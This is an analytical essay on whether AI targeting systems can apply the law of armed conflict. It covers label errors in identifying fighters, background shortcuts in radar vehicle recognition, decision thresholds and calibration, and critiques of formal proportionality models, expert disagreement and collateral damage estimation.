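Anyone can check whether a photograph is correctly labelled as a truck by looking at it again, but a second look won't show whether a man with a rifle belongs to an armed group. Schmitt and Schauss mention an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may carry the weapon only to protect himself from lawlessness, and a person digging beside a road, who may be planting a bomb. If a patrol searches the hole, the developers get a reliable label. If an aircraft kills the digger, or if everyone leaves him alone, the record may contain only what an analyst believed at the time. Patrols also don't choose which holes to search at random, so the cases with reliable labels are unrepresentative.

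Past errors therefore enter the training data, and the usual test will not reveal them. Suppose analysts labelled 1,000 men as fighters, but 200 of them were civilians with rifles. The team trains the software on half the records and tests it on the other half. If the software reproduces the analysts' labels perfectly, it scores 100 per cent while repeating their mistake about armed civilians, because the test measures only how well it predicts what an analyst would say.

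A person's legal status can also change within a single labelled clip. A fighter who is shooting at 14:00:05 may have dropped his weapon and raised his hands by 14:00:09, so one label for the whole ten-second clip will be wrong for part of it. Sari and Evans think that software could detect civilians fairly easily. Nominating people for attack is harder, because the system must also recognise people with special protection, such as those who are surrendering, and they say that fielding a system that cannot do this may be unlawful. In another of SIPRI's hypothetical cases, a weapon did not fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people in different cultures surrender with different gestures. Surrender is also rare, so there are few recordings to train on.

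A camera cannot detect membership of a group, so engineers look for proxies, which are observable traits or behaviours that tend to go with membership. SIPRI's examples include using prepaid phones and moving in groups with weapons, both of which may be normal among civilians in some places. Armed forces used proxies long before AI. SIPRI (2024), an earlier background paper, cites literature on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If past labels reflect that assumption, deleting age and sex from the inputs will probably not remove it, because height, gait, clothing and location carry much of the same information.

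The experts SIPRI cites disagree about whether such profiles are lawful. Some think that very general ones cannot satisfy the duty to assess each person in context, while others think the law gives armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI believes this discretion does not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. Its report draws on literature, interviews and invented cases, so it shows how these errors could arise but not how often they do.

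Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested language models on a related task, sorting written reports of incidents in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, including "battles" and "violence against civilians". They took the correct answers from ACLED, a conflict database that verifies its entries in several stages. Two models that they trained further on about 81,000 African entries matched ACLED in 94 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 62 to 79 per cent for four small general-purpose models. So software can learn a contested category from past cases, at least well enough to agree with careful human coders. But a written report usually describes who did what to whom, which a drone's camera may not show.

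The general-purpose models also made lopsided errors. Gemma labelled up to 18.29 per cent of battles as violence against civilians and never made the reverse mistake. Mistral was 22.5 percentage points worse at recognising violence against civilians in Nigeria when the actor was the state than when it was a non-state group. This gap is not visible in its overall accuracy there, which was 79 per cent. Larger models may do better, but a targeting system could also have good average accuracy while most of its mistakes concern one group of people.

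### Correct labels are not enough

Vehicle recognition avoids the problem of unknown correct answers, because whoever sets up a test collection knows which vehicle stood where, but it can still go badly wrong. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used MSTAR, the standard collection of radar images of ten military vehicle types. A modern network identified 99.1 per cent of the test vehicles correctly. Shaya then trained and tested it on images with the centre blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. It was still correct 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test images share the same background clutter, which the network can use instead of the vehicle.

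Such shortcuts can make a network less accurate in new scenes. On a newer collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types, accuracy was 96.8 per cent in the scenes used for training and 22.8 per cent in new ones. When Shaya showed the network only the vehicles, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A second network, which other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem and relied on the background even more.

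Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in a reference library. In one experiment, most vehicle types had training images from the viewing angle used in the test, but a few had none within 45 degrees of it. The network classified those few correctly 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had images from the test angle. It classified most of their images as types that the library covered. In the field, such a network could misclassify a poorly documented farm lorry as a well-documented military truck.

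This is one researcher's preprint on two public collections, and armed forces may have better data of their own. Still, published work suggests suitable images are hard to find. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses 24 training images for each of 15 military vehicle types, and its authors could find camouflaged examples of only seven. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) supplements a public collection with images from an operational environment and from trials in France and Norway. Testers also need to vary the conditions step by step. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) points out that it matters to operators whether a model gets worse gradually or fails suddenly as smoke or foliage hides more of a vehicle.

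### How certain is certain enough?

Even without these faults, most of a system's flags can be wrong when its targets are rare, as with the enemy vehicles in the valley. The table compares two possible settings for an illustrative population of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. Sensitivity is the share of fighters that the software flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag.

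| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Fighters flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Civilians flagged | 495 | about 50 |
| Total flagged | 590 | about 120 |
| Share of those flagged who are fighters | 16% | 59% |
| Fighters missed | 5 | 30 |

The first setting is 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate. The second setting is much better for civilians, but two in five of the people it flags are still civilians. For 95 per cent of those flagged to be fighters, the software could flag only about four of the 9,900 civilians. To show with reasonable confidence that its error rate is that low, testers would have to run it on more than 7,000 known civilians without a single false alarm.

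The choice between the settings depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter. Flagging him has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and leaving him alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when p is above this threshold:

```
threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)
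```

If a false alarm, which flags a civilian as a fighter, is 19 times as bad as a miss, which fails to flag a fighter, the threshold for flagging someone should be 19/20, or 0.95. If the two errors are equally bad, it should be 0.5. Many programs use 0.5 by default, so an engineer who never changes it has in effect decided that killing a civilian is no worse than sparing a fighter. If a flag leads only to a closer look by an analyst, a miss might be five times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 0.17 would be sensible, but that threshold would be indefensible if someone later connected the output to a weapon.

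The formula can also convert a certainty threshold into a ratio of harms. Sari and Evans's three candidates for "high certainty", 0.72, 0.81 and 0.98, imply that a false alarm is about 2.6, 4.3 or 49 times as bad as a miss. No test of the software can show which ratio is right. Choosing the single number that goes into the code is a legal and moral decision about how many fighters an army should let go to avoid killing one civilian, and it has to take into account the people those fighters may go on to kill.

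States have not settled the required level of certainty either. Schmitt and Schauss note that the Protocol's negotiators left it open. Under the British manual, people get the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. American forces in Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 American policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. None of these three standards is defined numerically.

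Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. In their inequality, the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. For an attack on one person, the chance that the weapon kills him is usually the same whoever he is, so it cancels out. Rearranging what remains gives the threshold formula, with the harm to a civilian as the loss from a false alarm and the military effect as the loss from a miss.

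Schmitt and Schauss do not take that last step, and they warn against applying their formulas mechanically. For example, suppose harm to a civilian counts as 19 and killing an ordinary fighter is worth 1, so the required certainty is the familiar 0.95. If killing a senior commander is worth 76, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the formula permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. That is hard to reconcile with Article 50. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, avoids this by setting a minimum. The attacker must always reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, and must be more certain still when the target matters less. Software would need a similar minimum because it cannot judge when the formula is no longer reliable.

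### What a score of 0.95 means

A threshold of 0.95 has its intended effect only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the software is right. If they do not, engineers can adjust them, and Muki and Owolabi used two standard methods to do so. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, which makes all its scores more or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a curve from the old scores to the observed frequencies. Muki and Owolabi assessed the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, so a score of 0.9 contributes 0.01 when the answer is yes and 0.81 when it is no.

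All of these methods require data on true outcomes. If the team has only analysts' labels, a calibrated score of 0.95 means that analysts would call 95 in 100 such people fighters, and the true number may be very different. Scores can also be accurate on average but wrong for one group. Suppose 1,000 people score 0.9 and 900 of them are fighters, so the score is accurate overall. If 200 of the 1,000 are armed herders and only 120 of those are fighters, the correct score for armed herders is 0.6.

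Calibration also depends on how common fighters are. Teams often train software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians so that it has enough examples of the rarer class. In such a dataset, a calibrated score of 0.95 means the odds that a person is a fighter are 19 to 1. In the population of 10,000, where there are 99 civilians for every fighter, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16 per cent. A 95 per cent probability would require a score of about 0.9995.

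*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind of change label shift, because the mix of classes changes while the members of each class still look the same. Engineers can correct for it if they know the new mix, but armies rarely have a reliable count of the fighters in a district. The correction fails if people or vehicles also start to look different, as they did in Shaya's new scenes. War also changes the population, so software calibrated on pre-war data may become less reliable after fielding. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict.

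### Could the law change to suit the software?

Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, is more optimistic that standards can be computed. He considers American negligence law, in which jurors decide whether a defendant acted as a reasonably prudent person would. Sheppard argues that this standard is vague enough to allow competing interpretations, some of which resemble rules. He therefore disputes the usual view that a computer cannot apply it because it specifies no clear procedure. People who want to automate the test can choose an interpretation that is easy to compute and compatible enough with existing law. For example, they might take "reasonable" to mean "average" and estimate average conduct from data. Sheppard thinks more orthodox interpretations could also become practical as technology improves.

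An armed force might similarly define "fighter", for its software, as "a person who has fired a weapon at our troops within the last minute". Labellers could often check this from video, which would remove much of the problem of missing ground truth. If the definition covers fewer people than the law allows an attacker to target, the main drawback is that the system misses some fighters, as with strict rules of engagement. Even this definition needs an exception for someone who has since surrendered. Being easy to compute does not make a definition lawful. "Any man aged 18 to 50 in this district" is also easy to compute, but it would expose thousands of civilians to attack.

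Averages are a poor guide here as well. If software judged a commander's decision by what most commanders had done before, a mistake would become lawful if it were common enough. Sheppard sees the general danger, describing averageness as a fringe interpretation that would tempt people because it would cost little. He remarks that courts could automate every dispute at once if society agreed to settle them with a wheel of fortune. He adds that even a good machine would end jurors' role in applying the law.

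His argument also relies on courts with the power to change the law, which the law of armed conflict mostly lacks. A court can change how negligence law works in its own jurisdiction, but a defence ministry that adopts a convenient definition of "fighter" does not change the treaty for anyone else. States' practice can change the law over time, as Vestner expects AI to do. Until then, other governments and any court that examines a strike can apply the older meaning.

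Sheppard's article is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how closely a computable definition would match the original standard. A military could investigate this by collecting incidents in which someone later established who the people were, and counting the people the law protected but the new definition would have exposed to attack. It would need reliable records of each person's true status, which most training files lack.

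## Can proportionality be expressed as a number?

Proportionality becomes an issue once the target is lawful. A commander may be certain that a building houses an enemy headquarters and still have to decide whether destroying it justifies killing people who live next door. Arkin's ethical governor compares the expected harm with a preset limit that rises with the target's importance, but someone has to supply both the limit and the measure of importance. Three researchers in the Netherlands have tried to write out the whole calculation.

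### A model built on the targeting cycle

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, describes a hypothetical system that could perform every legal test a commander applies before an attack. They were responding to critics who think no machine could apply distinction or proportionality. They call the design deliberately optimistic and aim to show that the tests can fit together in a program, without claiming that anyone can yet build all the parts.

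The design follows the six steps of the targeting cycle used by American and NATO forces. The commander analyses the goals set at a higher level, then looks for targets that would serve them and checks that they are military objectives. Proportionality and the duty to minimise harm apply mainly in the third step, capability analysis, when he compares weapons and ways of delivering them. He then assigns a weapon to the target. During execution, he and his subordinates repeat the tests until nobody can recall the weapon. Afterwards they assess the military effect and the damage to civilians, and start the cycle again.

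The software would compare decisions, defined in the model as combinations of a target, a weapon and a method of delivery. Bombing a headquarters by day and bombing it by night are therefore two decisions. For each decision, the software would predict the possible results and score them for military advantage and incidental harm, which in the model means harm to civilians and their property. Learned systems could do much of the predicting and scoring. Explicit rules would then apply the legal tests to the scores.

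Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, explain why they divide the work this way. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but few could say how much worse it is to destroy a museum full of art than a hotel with guests in it. If the enemy's high command met in either building, equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and the law accepts either decision as long as it is not unreasonable. Since commanders need not justify every weight they assign, Zurek and colleagues think an opaque learned system could do the scoring. They want the tests themselves to be explicit because someone may later have to establish why the system chose an attack.

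A military could use only part of the design, for example by letting a drone choose the least harmful angle of attack while a commander decides everything else. The commander remains legally responsible whether the military uses all of the design or only part of it.

### The three formulas

With MA for military advantage and IH for incidental harm, the formulas in the workshop paper amount to this:

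```
1. Choosing a target:   if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), select x; else select y
2. Proportionality:     an attack is legal if IH / MA ≤ p, and otherwise illegal
3. Minimising harm:     select the option with the lowest IH / MA
```

The first formula represents the duty in Article 57(3) to choose the least harmful of several targets with similar advantages. Suppose destroying either of two bridges brings an advantage of 50, but destroying the first causes a harm of 6 and destroying the second causes a harm of 2. The formula correctly selects the second bridge.

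The formula goes wrong when the advantages differ. If x is a bridge with an advantage of 50 and a harm of 2, and y is a depot with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 30, the first condition fails and the formula selects the depot under its "else" clause. If someone enters the targets in the opposite order, it selects the bridge. Article 57(3) does not cover this case, so the formula should leave both targets available for the other tests.

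The 2023 article corrects this by comparing only targets that offer the same advantage. A target now passes unless another offers that advantage with less harm. However, the new formula requires the two advantages to be exactly equal, while the treaty requires only "similar" advantages. If the first bridge scores 50.1 and the second 50, both pass, and the planner may choose the one that would cause three times the harm.

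An engineer could treat scores within 5 points of each other as similar, but this can rule out a target in favor of one whose advantage is not similar. If three targets have advantages of 50, 54 and 58 and harms of 1, 2 and 3, the second rules out the third because its advantage is similar and its harm is lower. The first rules out the second for the same reason. Only the first remains, although its advantage is 8 points below the third's.

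The second formula is the proportionality test. With p = 0.1, an attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 80 has a ratio of 0.05 and passes. If a more sceptical assessor scores the advantage at 35, the ratio is 0.114 and the same attack fails. The result changes at an advantage of 40. Neither paper proposes a value for p.

Any value of p would also be meaningless without the scales, so a lawyer would need to see them to know what he was approving. If each point of harm is one death and advantage runs from 0 to 100, p = 0.1 means that no attack may be expected to kill more than ten civilians, even if it would end the war. If the engineers extend the advantage scale to 1,000 without changing p, the limit rises to 100.

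The result also depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose one strike has an advantage of 80 and a harm of 4, and a second has an advantage of 40 and a harm of 6. The second strike fails on its own, with a ratio of 0.15. Together they have an advantage of 120 and a harm of 10, so they pass with a ratio of 0.083. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, so combining strikes is legitimate in some cases. The software needs a rule for when two strikes belong to the same attack, or planners could get a strike that fails approved by pairing it with one that passes.

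In the 2023 version, Zurek and colleagues replace harm with a score for civilian welfare, Civ, which falls as harm rises. Their proportionality test then reads:

```
MA ≤ p × Civ
```

As printed, this formula works backwards. Suppose two attacks would do equal harm, so that p × Civ is 50 for both. An attack with an advantage of 20 passes and one with an advantage of 80 fails, although the second is easier to justify. This is probably a slip, because the article describes the rule correctly in words and its third formula uses the same two scores correctly. If Civ is 1 divided by harm, the test should require MA × Civ to be at least 1/p. People can inspect explicit rules, but they may need to put numbers into this one to notice the mistake.

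The third formula is meant to express the duty to minimise harm. The table applies it to four hypothetical ways of attacking a headquarters in an office building.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Passes with p = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 80 | 12 | 0.15 | No |
| Small bomb by day | 80 | 4 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Small bomb by night | 70 | 1 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Single shot at the roof antenna | 5 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

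The formula selects the shot at the antenna, which would barely disrupt the headquarters. An option with no expected harm always has a ratio of zero, so no matter how small its advantage, it beats every option with any expected harm. If two options are harmless, the original formula selects neither, because it requires one ratio to be strictly lower than all the others.

Zurek and colleagues include a filter that should help, which discards any option that scores below the minimums the commander sets. With a minimum advantage of 40, it would discard the shot at the antenna. But their tests can run in parallel, and an option must pass all of them. Only the antenna shot passes the harm test, because it has the best ratio of the four, but it fails the commander's minimum. The two small bombs meet the minimum but fail the harm test. No option remains, so the system reports that no lawful attack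 can achieve the goal. Applying the commander's minimum first and comparing only the surviving options would solve this, and the system would choose the small bomb by night.

Minimising a ratio can also mean accepting more deaths. An attack with an advantage of 100 and a harm of 8 has a lower ratio of harm to advantage than one with an advantage of 40 and a harm of 4. Kwik and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that commanders only have to do what is feasible, and may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is a reasonable reading of "feasible", but the treaty requires attackers to minimise civilian losses, and a lawyer could fairly object to a formula that ranks the deadlier attack higher when the other would have been good enough.

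Some of the comparisons can be made without deciding how much advantage a life is worth. The small bomb by day achieves as much as the large one and does a third of the harm, so anyone who accepts the scores should reject the large bomb. Software needs only to rank the harms and the advantages to make such comparisons. Choosing between day and night is harder, because the commander must decide whether 10 points of advantage are worth three people's lives.

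### Where the scores come from

Zurek and colleagues say that the main difficulty is scoring the results rather than balancing the scores. They suggest two ways to score them. Engineers can write a formula that calculates a score from factors such as the weapon's characteristics and the number of civilians nearby, as existing systems do. Or people can score many possible results by hand, and engineers can train a system to predict the scores those people would give to new ones. They observe that the scores reflect human judgement in both cases, but leave open whether this amounts to human control.

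Advantage is harder to quantify than harm because it has no natural unit. The 2023 article treats it as a combination of narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. A related working paper, announced in the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022), sets out a model for weighing harm against advantage and discusses the problems it raises for explainability and the standard of the reasonable commander. Dividing advantage into parts makes the reasoning easier to follow, but someone then has to decide how many metres of ground are worth an hour of disruption. That would probably depend on the army's situation, such as whether it is retreating across a river or advancing towards a city.

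Annotators who score past strikes may know how they turned out, which the commander did not. Like investigators, annotators are supposed to disregard the outcome. Broude and Levy (2019) tested whether cognitive biases affect the judgements of laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience by giving them invented cases. A development team can avoid the problem fairly easily by showing annotators only the information available before the strike.

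Results are also uncertain, so the model uses expected scores. It multiplies the score of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. An attack with a 4 per cent chance of killing 100 people therefore has the same expected harm, 4, as an attack that will certainly kill four, although people may reasonably think the first is worse, or better. The model also leaves out results without a "reasonable chance" of happening. If the engineers set that limit at 5 per cent, the first attack's expected harm drops from 4 to 0.

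Switching from harm to civilian welfare can also change whether an attack passes when its harm is uncertain. Suppose an attack with an advantage of 35 is equally likely to do a harm of 1 or 7. The average harm is 4, so the ratio is 0.114 and the attack fails. Taken literally, the article's description makes welfare 1 divided by harm. The two welfare scores are then 1 and 0.143, and their average of 0.571 corresponds to a harm of 1.75. The ratio falls to 0.05 and the attack passes, although the facts of the attack and the value of p are the same. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) addresses the general problem of how to combine uncertainty with the scoring.

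*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page conference paper from the same group, presents a formal model and an experimental verification of a system that controls a device's compliance with the law. As with Arkin's simulations, an experiment on the rules cannot show that their inputs are sound. The 2023 article leaves testing whether anyone can obtain the scoring functions to future work. Until someone does that, the evidence for the model mostly concerns the rules, which are its easier half.

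A simulation can produce a proportionality score without showing that proportionality can be expressed as a number. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI agent assessing proportionality together, and in one use case the score stays slightly above zero. In other results, military advantage becomes sharply negative because the model makes it depend partly on how much authority the AI has. The paper presents the results as evidence that the model is useful, since authority returns to people when uncertainty rises. But destroying a headquarters brings the same military advantage whether a person or an AI decided to attack it, so the score does not measure what Article 57 requires a commander to compare.

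### Experts disagree about the limit

If experienced people broadly agreed on how many deaths were excessive, engineers could estimate p from their answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested for such agreement in *Unreliable Protection*. According to *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the research, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. They read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

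De Wijze and colleagues considered experts' judgement reliable if they gave similar answers, responded to relevant facts and resisted irrelevant influences. The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, unlike the laypeople. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing with one another. In both groups, the amount of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers.

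Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing number in almost the same terms as those used in the Dutch model. He said that nobody can name the coefficient by which to multiply military value to get the permitted number of casualties. The researchers had hoped experts would help them find it, he said. This casts some doubt on Zurek and colleagues' view that the balancing is the easy part.

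The two findings can be reconciled, though, because a person's answer to such a question does not show how he reached it. In the model, the largest permitted harm is p times the advantage. Suppose one officer would accept eight deaths and another four. They may both set p at 0.1 but score the advantage at 80 and 40, or both score the advantage at 80 but set p at 0.1 and 0.05. The first disagreement is about military facts and forecasts, and better intelligence might reduce it. The second is about the worth of civilian lives. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask about advantage separately, on a scale that everyone used the same way, or specify the advantage in terms that leave little to interpret.

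Disagreement also makes it hard to train software on experts' answers. Suppose three experts would accept 2, 10 and 60 deaths in the same case. The average is 24, which none of them proposed and two would think excessive. The median is 10, so using the average instead of the median, both routine methods, would more than double the number of permitted deaths. Software trained on the American officers' answers would probably permit more deaths than software trained on the Israeli officers', and a buyer in a third country might never learn which officers its supplier had asked.

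The study's two short scenarios leave out much of what a real headquarters knows, and officers who train and work together may agree more than strangers answering a questionnaire. The law also doesn't require everyone to agree, since a range of answers can be reasonable. But that range must have limits if the rule is to protect anyone, and the study gives little reason to think that experts agree on those limits.

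The follow-up article *In Bello Proportionality* goes further, arguing that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on a person's character. On this approach, one might ask whether a commander showed the restraint and concern for civilians that a decent commander would. It is hard to see what an engineer could encode from this, because the question is about a person's character.

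Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, gave a more practical response. Since experts don't agree on a number, he would apply the principle by examining what the armed force did before deciding to attack, and how it investigated harm to civilians afterwards. Software can help by requiring a planner to record the alternatives he considered, or by holding a strike until someone has looked at recent video of the street. But a careful process doesn't guarantee a defensible result. A commander could consider and document every alternative and still approve an attack expected to kill a hundred people in order to kill one rifleman.

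### What armed forces already quantify

Armed forces already put numbers on civilian harm through collateral damage estimation, a procedure for forecasting the deaths and damage a strike will cause around its target. The American version has five levels. At the early levels, analysts check whether any civilian building is within a standard distance of the target. If one is, they move on to calculations for a particular weapon, fuse and direction of attack. At the fifth level, they estimate casualties.

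A casualty estimate needs a figure for how many people are in the affected area. Suppose the blast would damage 2,000 square metres of an office building, and the planner uses a table with an assumed density of five people per 1,000 square metres by day and one by night. That gives ten people by day and two by night. If about half the people in a damaged area become casualties, the estimate is five by day and one by night, which gives the planner a good reason to wait until dark. The table doesn't account for a family that has moved into the offices because its home was bombed.

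Zurek and colleagues note that advanced estimation technology has predicted harm with high accuracy in deliberate targeting, where planners have time to prepare. But their definition of incidental harm covers foreseeable indirect effects as well as blast damage. Indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity, are much harder to calculate.

Investigators can check an estimate of harm after a strike, but no count of the dead can show that the harm was excessive. If planners predict an average of two deaths in each of 100 strikes, about 200 people should die. If investigators count 500, the method is wrong and the armed force can correct it. AI could therefore help a great deal with forecasting harm even if nobody ever agrees on p. *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* (Chapa, 2024) argues that armed forces have a moral obligation to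 improve commanders' predictions whenever they can. They can meet that obligation only if they also investigate strikes, because without a count of the dead nobody knows whether the predictions have improved.

Forecasting military advantage lies between the two. Investigators can sometimes determine whether destroying a bridge delayed an armoured column by two days, but how much that delay was worth is a separate question.

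Armed forces have also used casualty cut-offs to determine who must approve a strike. If the expected number of civilian deaths is above the cut-off, the strike needs approval from a higher commander or a minister. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians. According to press reports that summer, they proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved all of them.

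A cut-off is easy to encode and easy to encode wrongly:

```
the order:       if expected deaths > 30, refer the strike to the defence secretary
a faulty copy:   if expected deaths ≤ 30, approve the strike
```

The order leaves a lower-ranking commander to judge any strike expected to kill 30 civilians or fewer. The faulty copy removes that judgement. It would approve a plainly unlawful attack, such as one expected to kill 25 people in order to destroy a parked motorcycle. A strike expected to kill 35 might be lawful if it would stop a major offensive. Subordinates can make the same mistake without any software if they come to regard 30 as the number of deaths they are allowed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also uses such figures, drawing on military practice to set thresholds of acceptable civilian harm for testing language models' military decisions.

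A more ambitious scheme would set a limit on civilian harm for each type of target. A military might allow two expected civilian deaths for a rocket launcher and ten for a headquarters, and let an autonomous weapon system apply the figures. A commander would then have made the proportionality judgement in advance, but the military advantage of destroying a target can change afterwards. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city brings a far greater advantage than destroying one that has run out of rockets, yet the scheme would permit two deaths for either. Short expiry times and narrow categories would reduce the problem but give the commander more work.

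A military can also avoid the calculation by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. Kwik and colleagues point out that the tests for proportionality and minimising harm can be skipped if a weapon will operate only in an exclusively military environment, and that a weapon bad at telling military from civilian objects might still be lawful under water. The military would have to be right that no civilians are present, and many seas contain fishing boats. But showing that an area has no civilians is often much easier than agreeing on how many deaths a target justifies.

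### The case for a number that people can inspect

An officer who writes "proportionate" in a log gives other people almost nothing to check. If a headquarters instead records the expected deaths and the type of target for every strike, a military lawyer might find after a year that one brigade accepted up to six deaths to destroy a mortar and another never accepted more than one. There may be a good explanation, such as heavier fire on the first brigade, but the lawyer can now ask for it. Records can also reveal manipulation. If many estimates come to 29 or 30 and hardly any to 31, planners have probably been adjusting their assumptions to stay below a cut-off.

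This is a real benefit, and critics of quantification have to compare the formula with what it would replace. Commanders who reject numbers still accept some deaths and refuse others, and their reasons may be inconsistent without anyone noticing. De Wijze and colleagues found the disagreement among people working without software. A formula would at least treat two identical cases alike if they were given the same scores.

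But inspection helps only with what the record contains. A ratio of 0.114 looks like a measurement, even though the advantage of 35 used to calculate it may be one officer's impression. If the harm could plausibly be anything from 1 to 9 and the advantage anything from 35 to 80, the ratio could be anything from 0.0125 to 0.257, about a twentyfold range. With a threshold of p = 0.1, the attack could then pass or fail. A display that showed only "0.114: excessive" or "0.05: proportionate" would hide this uncertainty from the commander and from anyone who later reviewed the decision.

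A more useful display would show the forecast and the minimum military advantage at which the expected harm becomes acceptable. It could show that the strike will probably kill about four civilians and possibly as many as nine, and that with p = 0.1 the expected harm is acceptable only if the advantage is at least 40. It would also have to show what an advantage of 40 means, perhaps by listing three earlier strikes that commanders had scored at 40. The commander would still have to decide whether striking this headquarters offered that much advantage.

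A program could also use two limits instead of one. It could block attacks with a ratio so high that hardly any expert would defend them, and refer the rest to a person. This uses the formula where disagreement matters least, and a mistaken block would mean a missed military opportunity rather than civilian deaths. Automatically approving attacks below a lower limit would be riskier, because a ratio could also be low if the software had failed to detect people in the building. To set the upper limit, a military would need to know how much its own commanders disagree. It could find out by giving a few dozen of them the same realistic cases and asking each to score the military advantage, then name the largest number of civilian deaths he would accept.

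## How does operators' knowledge get into a system?

Asking commanders to score the same cases is a simple form of knowledge elicitation, getting people's expertise into a form that others can use. Engineers learned how hard this is in the 1980s, when companies and armed forces were building expert systems, which were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement with rules. An engineer would interview a doctor or a geologist, write rules, run them on test cases, show the specialist the mistakes and add more rules. This could take years. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and others called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because finding out what to put into the software took longer than writing it.

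The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell, like the sonar operator who cannot explain how he picks out a submarine. Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, thought instead that there was often no hidden rule to find. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor taught, but an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and no longer uses that rule. A better interview may bring out more of what an expert knows if Polanyi is right, but if Dreyfus is right, an expert pressed for a rule may simply repeat one from training.

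*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a report for the United States Army, compares expertise to fluency in a language, which nobody can explain by listing sounds, grammar and vocabulary. Engineers no longer have to state every rule, because systems can now learn from examples, but they still have to decide which experts the system should learn from and what to record.

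### Interviews about real incidents

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which attackers have spent months driving cars full of explosives at the gate of a military base in a city. The cars look like civilian traffic until the drivers accelerate near the gate. The base has remotely activated guns that can stop a light vehicle, but a guard has very little time to judge whether an approach is hostile. Software meant to help him would need to detect whatever experienced guards notice.

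Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, think and decide while doing a job. An analyst at the gate might start by reading the standing orders, then watch several shifts, list the guards' tasks and ask what makes each one difficult. This would show when guards need judgement, such as when a driver ignores the stop sign, but probably not how a good guard exercises it.

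Klein and MacGregor's critical decision method is designed to find that out. Experts handle routine cases automatically and struggle to describe what they do, while in a completely new case they are novices like everyone else. The interviewer therefore asks about an unusual incident that someone less experienced might have handled badly. The interview has five steps:

1. The guard and the interviewer choose an incident, usually from the last three months.
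2. The guard tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw up a timeline, and usually a map.
4. The interviewer asks what the guard saw, heard and expected each time his view of the situation changed.
5. For each decision, the interviewer asks what else he could have done, what a less experienced guard might have done, and what information he wanted but lacked.

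Suppose a guard describes holding his fire when a van sped up 80 metres from the gate. At first he can say only that it "didn't look right for an attack". Going through the timeline, he remembers that the van sat high on its springs, so it was not carrying a heavy load, and that the driver kept looking in his mirror at a lorry close behind. The standing orders mention neither cue. The engineers learn from his account that the camera has to show the van's suspension and the traffic behind it.

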